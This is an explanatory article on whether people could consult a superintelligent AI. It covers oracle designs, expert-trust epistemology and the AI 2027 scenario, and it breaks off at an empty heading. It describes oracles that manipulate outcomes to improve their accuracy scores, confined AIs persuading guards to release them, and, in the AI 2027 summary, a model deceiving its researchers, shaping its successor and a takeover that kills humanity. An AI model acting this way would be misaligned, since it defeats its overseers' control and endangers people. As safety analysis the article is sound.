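# Whether humans will interact directly with superintelligent AI, and what that would require

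## What it would mean to talk with a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Most writing about such systems deals with whether people could control them and when they might arrive. A narrower question is whether people would talk with one, and what would have to be true for its answers to be useful. People consult a far more capable adviser because they cannot work out the answer alone, which also makes it hard for them to notice when the answer is wrong.

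No superintelligence is publicly known to exist, so the evidence about talking with one comes from thought experiments, forecasts, and people who have dealt with AI systems that already surpass them at some tasks.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He had used the word in much the same sense since at least *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Under this definition, outperforming every human at one task is not enough, so a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor do not qualify. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) classes both as "savants", though it is plainer to call such systems superhuman in their field.

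*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter.

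*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, for which a friend's dropped teacup takes several hours to reach the carpet. At that speed, a ten-second pause before a person's reply would give the mind about 28 hours to think. At a million times human speed, a digital emulation of a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Humans could have reached the same conclusions given centuries, so a patient reader could in principle follow the reasoning, though not all of it in one lifetime.

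*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. If that comparison is apt, some of the system's reasoning might be impossible to explain to a person, even at great length. Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually give rise to the others, so the differences between them would matter most in the early years.

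It is unclear what a collective superintelligence should be compared with. A commenter in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of the same chapter, pointed out that humanity as a whole is already superintelligent next to any one person, and that Bostrom seems to compare the collective form with today's collectives instead. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, set a similarly high bar by requiring a system to be more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. They add that such a system would still not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or restore the climate, so an adviser of this kind could still have to say that it did not know.

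Intelligence may also not lie on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many goals in many environments, which no single number can capture without arbitrary choices. On this view, AI systems can combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, and even the most capable will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy. A silly mistake by such a system would not be enough to show that its other answers were poor.

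### Vallor's objection to the label

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that calling AI "superhuman" leads people to think less of their own agency, because it ranks machines above people on speed and accuracy and leaves out most of what being human involves. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She agrees with him that powerful and unreliable AI needs far better governance.

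Bengio uses the word more modestly, to mean a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Downes, who writes for educators, calls it "a bit of a straw man" to argue from the limits of present systems, and asks what a brain does beyond computation that silicon could also perform. That reply doesn't refute Vallor's main point, because Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, and a system could meet it and still be, in her phrase, "dark inside". This would hardly matter in some conversations, such as one about whether a proof is valid, but it might matter a good deal in advice about a marriage or a dying parent, because people often want such advice from someone who knows what loss is like.

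### Language models and their memory

The AI systems that people now converse with are chatbots built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numerical connections, that learns from text to predict what comes next. According to Nautilus, the network adjusts these connections during training until its answers are reliably good. The model ordinarily retains nothing from a conversation, so the chatbot's software supplies it with the exchange so far at each turn. A chatbot can "remember" earlier conversations because the software stores notes or extracts from them and adds these to the text it supplies. A persistent interlocutor is a system that remembers earlier conversations in this way and that a person talks with over months or years.

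### Direct, relayed or none

Interaction is direct when a person puts questions to the most capable AI system and receives its own words. It is relayed when a weaker AI system, or other people, pass on or interpret its output. Most dealings with human organizations today are relayed. For example, a patient who writes to a hospital consults an institution whose staff collectively know far more than any individual, and gets a reply from one of them.

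An intermediary loses some of what it passes on. Genewein and colleagues provide a small example of this concern when they invite human readers to have an AI assistant summarise their report and instruct the assistant, among other things, not to compress certain lists into fewer points. Anyone can open that report, which was written for humans, and see what the assistant left out. A person who received a superintelligence's conclusions through an intermediary might be unable to do this, either because the original was secret or because they couldn't understand it.

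The remaining possibility is that people do not interact meaningfully with a superintelligence. It might never be built, either because progress stalls near human level, which Genewein and colleagues leave open, or because governments forbid it. Hundreds of public figures signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. If it is built, its owners might keep it closed to the public and use it only for internal research. Or it might pursue aims of its own that do not involve talking with humans.

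### What direct interaction would require

The most obvious requirement is access: whoever runs the system has to let people use it, at a price they can afford. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But the estimate applies to today's abilities, and direct interaction means using the best system available at the time, which may need much more computing power and which its owners may have reasons to withhold. The scenario *AI 2027* and the plans for "personal superintelligence" are test cases for this requirement.

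A person must also be able to understand the answers, and understanding comes in degrees. Someone may understand what the adviser recommends but not why, or understand why in one case but be unable to apply the lesson to the next. The best tests of this are chess and Go, whose players have spent years taking advice from programs that no human can beat.

The adviser must also not mislead. It might mislead because it is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its makers or users intend, or because its makers trained it to persuade. It might also be sycophantic, with a tendency to tell users what pleases them at the cost of accuracy. The oracle is a thought experiment about whether a superintelligence would be safe to consult if it could act on the world only by answering questions. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 measure how far existing systems can shift people's opinions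 in conversation.

Without a guarantee that a superintelligence is honest, people would need a way to check what it tells them. Some advice is checkable, meaning that the recipient can confirm it is correct with less work than it took to produce, and without trusting the adviser. For example, finding the two prime factors of an enormous number can be beyond every computer on earth, but confirming them takes one multiplication. Advice to change career can't be checked this way. Two methods are meant to widen the range of what people can check. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The other is formal proof, for example of the Riemann hypothesis, written so that a small program can check every step.

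Last, people have to keep exercising their own judgement after long use of the system. They need calibrated trust, which means relying on the adviser as often as its accuracy warrants and no more. A single conversation is little evidence of whether people can do this over a year of daily use with a system that remembers them. The history of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that some people kept as a long-term companion, provides some evidence.

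These requirements can partly substitute for one another. People who can fully check a system's advice have much less need for it to be honest, and few would bother to check if they were certain of its honesty. Checking is also different from understanding, since a program can confirm a proof that no mathematician follows, and a listener can follow every word of a false explanation. Interacting through a relay does not remove the requirements, because the person then has to trust both the relay and the system behind it. Forecasters disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive, so it is unclear how soon these issues will matter in practice.

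### Goldman's novice and the experts

Philosophers studied a human version of the checking problem long before chatbots. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. His novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them, and lacks the time or ability to become an expert before deciding. Goldman argued that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones, so he found John Hardwig too bleak in describing a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. He examined five kinds of evidence that could give a novice such reasons.

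The experts' arguments are the most direct evidence of which expert to trust. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot establish whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so the novice can seldom judge them on their merits. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, that is some indirect evidence of greater expertise, although Goldman warns that polish and quickness can mislead. This test is less reliable for a superintelligent adviser, which could probably out-argue any human whether or not it was right.

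Agreement from other experts looks more solid, and Goldman spends the most care on it. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and that a second expert, Y, then agrees. The strength of the combined evidence is a ratio, which shows how much likelier the two endorsements are if H is true than if H is false:

P(X and Y believe H | H) / P(X and Y believe H | not H) = [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

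Suppose X would endorse H 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The first factor is then 3, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 75%. If Y is equally good and judges independently, the second factor is also 3, the product is 9, and confidence rises to 90%. But if Y echoes X, with the same 80% chance of agreeing whether H is true or false, the second factor is 1 and the novice should stay at 75%, no matter how many others echo X in the same way.

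David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, which he thinks rests on an illegitimate assumption. If experts are equally likely to agree on a claim whether it is true or false, their agreement adds no evidence for it, so the question is how often this is the case with real experts. This is a problem for a superintelligence because the only peers able to agree with it would be other AI systems, possibly copies of the same one, whose agreement might be mere repetition.

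Third-party appraisals include ratings, degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Human examiners would know less than a superintelligence, and an equally capable AI examiner would itself need to be examined.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. He considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious, because outsiders can hardly see it and it also corrupts the testimony of every colleague they might ask. A novice can look up who owns an AI system and how the owner makes money, but has no comparable way to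 find out what aims training has given the system.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers even without the expert's knowledge, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If an expert repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can know that the expert's method works without knowing what it is. Experts who have proved themselves can then train others and vouch for them, which gives novices reason to trust those people too.

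People normally get their credentials from teachers or from others of comparable skill, but a superintelligence would have to get them from people it had surpassed. Its track record would also cover only questions whose answers had already been checked, and a system that intended to deceive could answer all of those truthfully and still lie about a more important one.

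## The oracle: a superintelligence that only answers questions

According to the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom suggested the name "oracle" for an AI system that can only answer questions. People have often proposed such systems as a way to benefit from a superintelligence without giving it power to act. Humans would make every decision, so they could ignore any advice they disliked. The proposal is the oldest detailed plan for talking with a superintelligence, and most objections to it start from the fact that people act on the answers they get.

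### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with two other kinds of system. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own, possibly to pursue very long-range aims. If someone wanted a cure for malaria, an oracle would supply the formula for a drug, and a genie would manufacture the drug and then stop. A sovereign with the general task of protecting public health might already be distributing it. In *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, one reader suggested search engines as present-day counterparts to oracles, industrial robots to genies and automated trading systems to sovereigns.

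Bostrom considered a genie more dangerous than an oracle. Anyone worried enough to keep a genie under tight physical control might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions. But he also thought that each kind of system could do roughly what the others could, and that it isn't obvious which is safest. Even an oracle that works perfectly serves whoever asks the questions, so a dictator could ask it how to stay in power. One member of the reading group saw this as a reason to give the system some autonomy, so that it could refuse a genocidal command.

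In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) argued that a superintelligence would have great power to steer the future towards its goals, that those goals might be flawed, and that solving this problem in general had proved considerably harder than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions leaves it fewer ways to do harm if its makers got its goals wrong. They also considered how to measure an oracle's accuracy, which questions would be safe to ask, and how it might exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

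### Why an answer is also an action

An oracle that can only answer questions still affects the world through what people do with its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore doubt that containment alone would be enough. They note that in informal role-plays, the person playing a confined AI surprisingly often persuaded the guard to release it.

A less dramatic problem arises even if the oracle has no interest in its own release. Designers would naturally reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and the usual way to do this is with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest average score for reporting what it really expects. A common example is the squared error with a minus sign in front, where F is the value that eventually occurs and o is the oracle's forecast:

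S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

The average score then has two parts:

average score = −(variance of F) − (average of F − o)²

The variance measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second part measures how far the forecast lies from the average outcome. If the forecast has no effect on events, the oracle can't change the variance, so its best choice is to report the average. If people respond to the forecast, both parts depend on o, and the oracle can also improve its score by making the world more predictable.

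Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. If the oracle forecasts $100 for next month, traders carry on as before, and the price ends up at $90 or $110 with equal probability. The forecast is right on average and earns an average score of −100. Suppose instead that the oracle forecasts $0. Traders who trust it sell their shares, banks refuse to renew the company's loans, and the company goes bankrupt. The forecast is exactly right and earns a score of 0, the best possible. An oracle that maximises this score would therefore forecast $0 and bankrupt a sound company. Judging the oracle by its track record, as Goldman suggested for human experts, would not reveal the problem, because the record would be perfect.

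Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed mathematically and in simulations that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way. An oracle that answers in free text has even more room to do so, because it can look for the wording most likely to make its answer come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that people who ask about future dangers instead want predictions that keep those dangers from happening. If an oracle warns of a bank failure and regulators then save the bank, an ordinary accuracy score would penalize the oracle for the warning.

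### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is to reward the oracle only in cases where nobody reads its answer. The oracle gives an answer, and chance decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally, say once in a hundred questions, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic scorer then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rule is

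R = I_E × S(F, o)

where R is the reward, E is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If erasures have probability q, the oracle's average reward is q times its average score during erasures. Multiplying every answer's score by the same q does not change which answer is best, so erasures can be rare. With a proper scoring rule, the best forecast is

o = average of F, given E

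which is what would happen on average if nobody saw the forecast.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same design as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode the reward is always zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing events. In reward mode nobody reads the answer, so it cannot influence events. This removes the incentive to crash the share price in the example above. In reward mode, traders never see the forecast of $0, so the price still ends up at $90 or $110 and the forecast scores −10,100 on average, while the forecast of $100 still scores −100.

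Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which nobody saw its forecast, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its public forecasts remained wrong because it still forecast 6 for a company that would earn 7.8. A network rewarded for accuracy in public could have been exactly right by forecasting 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but that forecast would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

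A counterfactual oracle suits questions with a clear, measurable outcome, especially if reading the answer would make little difference to that outcome. It is also good at warning of disasters that people hope to prevent, because it forecasts what will happen if nobody hears the warning. It could attempt a formal proof, which an automatic scorer could mark. It would be useful for judging whether a medical treatment works, but only if someone tested the treatment whenever the oracle's answer was erased. The operators also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because if the first oracle expected this, its forecast would take into account people's reaction to the second oracle's answer.

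The design works badly when the outcome depends on what the person asking does with the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that the premise "nobody reads this" is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the answer "describes the wrong world". A patient who asks how she will be in five years wants to know how she will be after hearing the prognosis and changing her habits. Explanations are also difficult, because a good explanation is one that its reader understands, and this oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

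### The short-list oracle

The second remedy lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operators write a list of permitted answers that they believe to be safe, and the oracle picks one. In the most extreme version the list contains only "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle, and one of their examples is a list of companies from which the oracle picks the share that will do best over the next week. They suggest the reward

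R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen share achieves. With 11 companies, the oracle earns 1 for picking the best performer, 0.5 for the sixth best and 0 for the worst.

The reward for each question has to be final before the next question begins. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same problem arises when operators use several oracles to work around a short list of allowed answers. They can split a question with 1,024 possible answers into two questions with 32 possible answers each, but two oracles could coordinate their replies unless the operators can score the first reply before consulting the second oracle.

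An answer could still be self-fulfilling, because traders may buy whichever share the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had said nothing. If traders buy the share that was going to win anyway, it just wins by more. But if the list consists of small companies whose shares rarely trade, naming any one of them might be enough to make it win.

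This design can handle some questions that an automatic scorer can't. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of several research projects is most promising. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective. But this kind of oracle can't suggest a project that nobody put on the list, and people would presumably consult a superintelligence largely for ideas they hadn't had.

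### Answers that allow for their own effects

Later researchers have looked for ways to ask an oracle about outcomes that depend on its answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a contest for cases where someone asks what would happen under each of several options and then chooses one. Several predictors make forecasts, and each is rewarded only for how much it outscores the others. In theory, a predictor then gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because its rivals' forecasts also become more accurate. The contest would be less reassuring if the predictors were copies of one system and could coordinate.

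Heitzig describes a different problem, where several answers may each come true once people have read them. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, people withdraw their money and effort, and 10% is correct. If it announces 90%, everyone works harder, and 90% is correct. An announcement of 80% would also come true, though that outcome would be unstable. The oracle's choice among these figures therefore affects the startup's chances, and the founder's question gives it no basis for choosing.

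As a remedy, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, using a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. In a simple version, the rule starts from the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, say 40%. Announcing 40% would discourage people enough to lower the chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it further, and the sequence settles at 10%. The oracle therefore reports a range of 10% to 40%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling figure gives 10% to 90%, which would hardly help the founder. Both versions require the oracle to estimate how people would react to every possible report, although they will see only one, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn to do this.

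### Whether an oracle needs goals

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and will do whatever earns it the most reward. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against other researchers' hope of building an oracle with no goals. Any hard question has far more wrong answers than right ones, so a system that reliably finds the right ones must search effectively and decide how to use its computing power. It therefore has at least the goal of finding correct answers, and more computers would help it do so. LessWrong describes an extreme case in which the oracle turns everything around it into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought people overlook the goal because answering a simple question, such as what time it is, doesn't feel to them like pursuing one.

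His argument shows that an oracle must select among possible answers, but that alone doesn't mean it must also select among actions in the world. A chess program searches through millions of positions without trying to obtain a faster computer, because it evaluates only chess positions. An oracle that could answer any question would know about computers, so the dispute is over whether its training would give it any reason to use that knowledge.

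In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but is not an agent, meaning that it does not choose actions to bring about outcomes. To prevent it from becoming one, they suggest using a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world and restricting the system to counterfactual questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the same programme and defines honesty strictly: the system's answer must depend only on its data and starting assumptions, not on the consequences of giving that answer. For example, an oracle that met this definition would never base a bankruptcy forecast on the fact that the forecast itself would cause the bankruptcy. However, the paper's arguments are only semi-formal, and whether ordinary training would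 produce such a system at superhuman ability is an open question.

### Conitzer's ants

The computer scientist Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even if researchers solve these problems and a superintelligence is honest and willing to help, people might be unable to give it sensible instructions. It would probably have options that no human could have imagined, and human concepts would fit those options badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

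The humans in the fourth memoir are oracles. They may study whatever they like, but they can help the ants only by telling them things. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, though the ants cannot always escape a predator they know about. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless.

Giving the humans more freedom brings other problems. In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, they may take only actions that the ants would recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal. Humans who may do anything except alter the anthill devote whole planets to protecting it, while the ants don't know that other planets exist. In the last memoir, a council tries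 to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand these options would have to be very different from real ants.

The analogy with ants is weakest on language. Unlike an ant, a person can ask what a word means, request an example and then ask again. For most of history nobody knew that microbes cause infectious disease, but children now learn this at school. People can also benefit from advice before they understand it. Villagers who boil their water on a doctor's orders can see whether fewer of them fall ill.

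Conitzer considers a version of this reply, in which language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, keep extending human understanding. He finds it fairly plausible but says it works only if nothing important is permanently beyond what humans can learn, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. As counterevidence, he cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after its development. But that has not stopped physicists from making very accurate predictions with quantum theory, or engineers from using it to build lasers and transistors. The comparison with ants also suits Bostrom's quality superintelligence better than a system that is merely fast.

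Being able to ask questions helps less if the person doesn't know what to ask. The host of the reading group on Bostrom's book imagined a genie that describes its plans and waits for approval, but is slightly wrong about what people value. The future is too large to describe in full, so the genie has to summarise, and the listener can object only to what the summary includes. Because the genie is slightly wrong about people's values, it may not know which details would bother the listener, and so may leave them out. A smooth explanation might also persuade the listener without informing them, and the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence of this risk.

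### Why people may prefer systems that act

Conitzer also wonders whether people would eventually give in to incentives to let an oracle act in the world directly, since having a person read, approve and carry out every answer slows everything down. The reading group's host thought that this delay might matter little compared with avoiding a catastrophe and still be too large for closely supervised systems to compete with autonomous ones.

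It would also take little work to turn an oracle into an agent. Someone could write a program that queries the oracle for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. AI agents in 2026 work in much the same way. A language model produces text, and the software around it, known as a scaffold, converts some of that text into actions such as editing files or running programs. People use these agents because they want a system that does the work as well as describing it. This is only modest evidence of how people would use a superintelligence, since a faulty change to a program is usually easy to undo and people might be more careful with a system that could do irreversible harm. But companies and governments that insisted on human approval would still worry about rivals that did not.

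Some advocates of non-agentic AI now plan for a world that contains agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how a powerful predictor with no goals of its own could supervise them. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate checks and controls help determine whether the installation goes ahead. Most questions to the predictor would then come from other software. A person using such a system would talk to the agent and might never ask the predictor anything.

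## Who would do the talking: AI 2027 and the plans for personal superintelligence

Whoever runs a superintelligence will decide who can ask it questions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to imagine those decisions, is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month as its AI systems take over AI research and then surpass humans at everything. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on a RAND leaderboard. They and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

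*AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures, and its writers' median dates were somewhat later than the dates in it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that vague claims are more likely to come true than detailed ones, but thought it useful to work through specifics even if each one is unlikely. The story specifies who can talk with the newest system at each stage.

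### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, an AI system, in late 2025 and at first uses it only for its own research. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after competitors have caught up with its previous public model. For most of that year, anyone who pays can talk with something close to the best AI in the world.

This ends in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, though it also wants to keep the system working on research. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, 200 OpenBrain staff, 10 of whom work on alignment, and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Chinese spies also know, and China steals the system in February.

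Agent-3 follows in March. It reasons partly in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry far more information than words and that people can't easily interpret. To learn what it is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a translation or rely on imperfect tools. They still interact with it directly, because they receive its own words, but those words only summarize its reasoning.

In AI 2027, the President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to examine models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release to outsiders, so British officials see nothing. By June, most of OpenBrain's own staff have little to contribute. When the best of them suggest an idea, they often get back a report that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

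In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors release systems in July that are nearly as capable as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling the public Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much. One in ten Americans now considers an AI a close friend. In August, the White House gives close allies limited access to Agent-3 itself.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain's staff now relate to the copies roughly as a board of directors relates to a company. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that it is misaligned.

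The public uses weaker models than OpenBrain does, for commercial as well as safety reasons. Serving customers takes up chips that could be used for research, and OpenBrain designs Agent-3-mini to avoid slowing its internal work. But competition also pushes OpenBrain to release models, and it releases both Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini in response to its rivals. In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads those rivals by three to nine months. A company with a smaller lead would risk losing customers by holding back its models, but it might do so anyway if it thought a month of automated research was worth more than a month of sales.

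### Access in the two endings

After the leak, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. "AI 2027" has an ending for each result.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. When people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations, because clear ones might help them correct its successor's aims. It then designs that successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk with Agent-5's charismatic avatar by video call, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. A wider circle in government, business and the media gets smaller AIs designed by Agent-5.

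In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to everyone in mid-2028. Even people who are suspicious of it often "mellow out" after long conversations with it. Two years later, a system that Agent-5 designed with its Chinese counterpart kills almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, and OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who isolate versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions. The copies all come up with the same simple lie, that their methods are beyond human understanding, but they contradict one another when the researchers press them on details. This is the story's best case for using direct interaction to catch a deceptive system. It works because the questioners are experts and the copies can't confer, much as Goldman's novice learns from a second expert only if that expert is not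 echoing the first. The company shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in English.

For some time, few people have access to the strongest models. All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with these models, so nobody can secretly ask for help in outmanoeuvring the others. The committee exempts consumers' conversations to protect their privacy, but this makes little difference because consumers don't have the strongest models yet. By February 2028, Safer-3 is advising the President and OpenBrain's chief executive. The committee later gives both main parties equal access to it for the election campaign.

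In May, the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending. The smaller version has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. By 2029, people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer questions about their lives honestly, "except on certain topics".

The race ending gives people more access. Senior officials can talk with the newest system two months earlier, and the public gets the full version instead of a smaller one. But a misaligned system that wanted influence would also want as many people as possible to consult it, so wide access is no evidence that a system is safe to consult. In the slowdown ending, the developers have better grounds for trusting the system, but its users don't know what instructions it is following. AI 2027 recommends neither course.

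### How much a person could read

Even people with full access could take in only a tiny part of what such systems produce. At 240 words a minute, someone who reads for eight hours takes in

240 × 60 × 8 = 115,200 words.

*AI 2027* puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second and has Agent-3 think 30 times faster, at 300 words a second. A single copy therefore gets through 115,200 words in under six and a half minutes. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and if they work around the clock they produce

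200,000 × 300 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 trillion words a day.

Keeping up would take 45 million people who did nothing but read. The table repeats the calculation for later systems. Its last row uses AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, which estimates what a leading company could run on 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027.

| System | Copies | Words per second, each | Words per day | Full-time readers needed |
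|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | 200,000 | 300 | 5.2 trillion | 45 million |
| Agent-4 | 300,000 | 500 | 13 trillion | 113 million |
| Safer-3 | 400,000 | 750 | 26 trillion | 225 million |
| Superintelligence, end of 2027 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 43 trillion | 375 million |

These figures count thinking as well as finished work. Most of the output would be drafts, failed attempts and computer code, and much of the thinking would not be in words. Even if only one word in a million of Agent-4's output deserved human attention, that would be 13 million words a day, enough to occupy 113 readers. The 250 people in the original Agent-2 group could together read 28.8 million words a day, which Agent-4 produces in about a fifth of a second.

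None of this prevents conversation, because someone who asks a question needs to read only the answer. A person reads about 4 words a second, so one copy of Agent-4 could write fast enough for 125 readers, and all 300,000 copies could write for 37.5 million. Hard questions would lower that number considerably, because Agent-4 would spend much longer thinking than writing. Still, OpenBrain could probably let millions of people talk with Agent-4 if it were willing to interrupt Agent-4's research.

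People can't read the work behind the answers. In the slowdown ending, the copies of Safer-3 keep reports ready on the 100 questions that leaders seem most likely to ask, each with an executive summary. If each report ran to 20,000 words, reading all 100 would take more than 17 working days, while reading 500-word summaries would take about three and a half hours. A busy president would read only the summaries, putting him in the same position as the listener whose genie summarises its plans. When the President in the story asks how to proceed, Safer-3 offers him three strategies: do nothing, race China or make a deal. He chooses to race, and he would have had trouble noticing if Safer-3 had left out a fourth option.

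Checking takes even longer than reading. In AI 2027, humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help monitor it. The humans then depend on a monitor that is less capable than the system it watches. They could instead pick a few reports at random and trace every claim in them. If they checked 1% of the reports this way, and 100 of the reports were false, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If only one report were false, the chance would be 1%.

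### Plans to give everyone access

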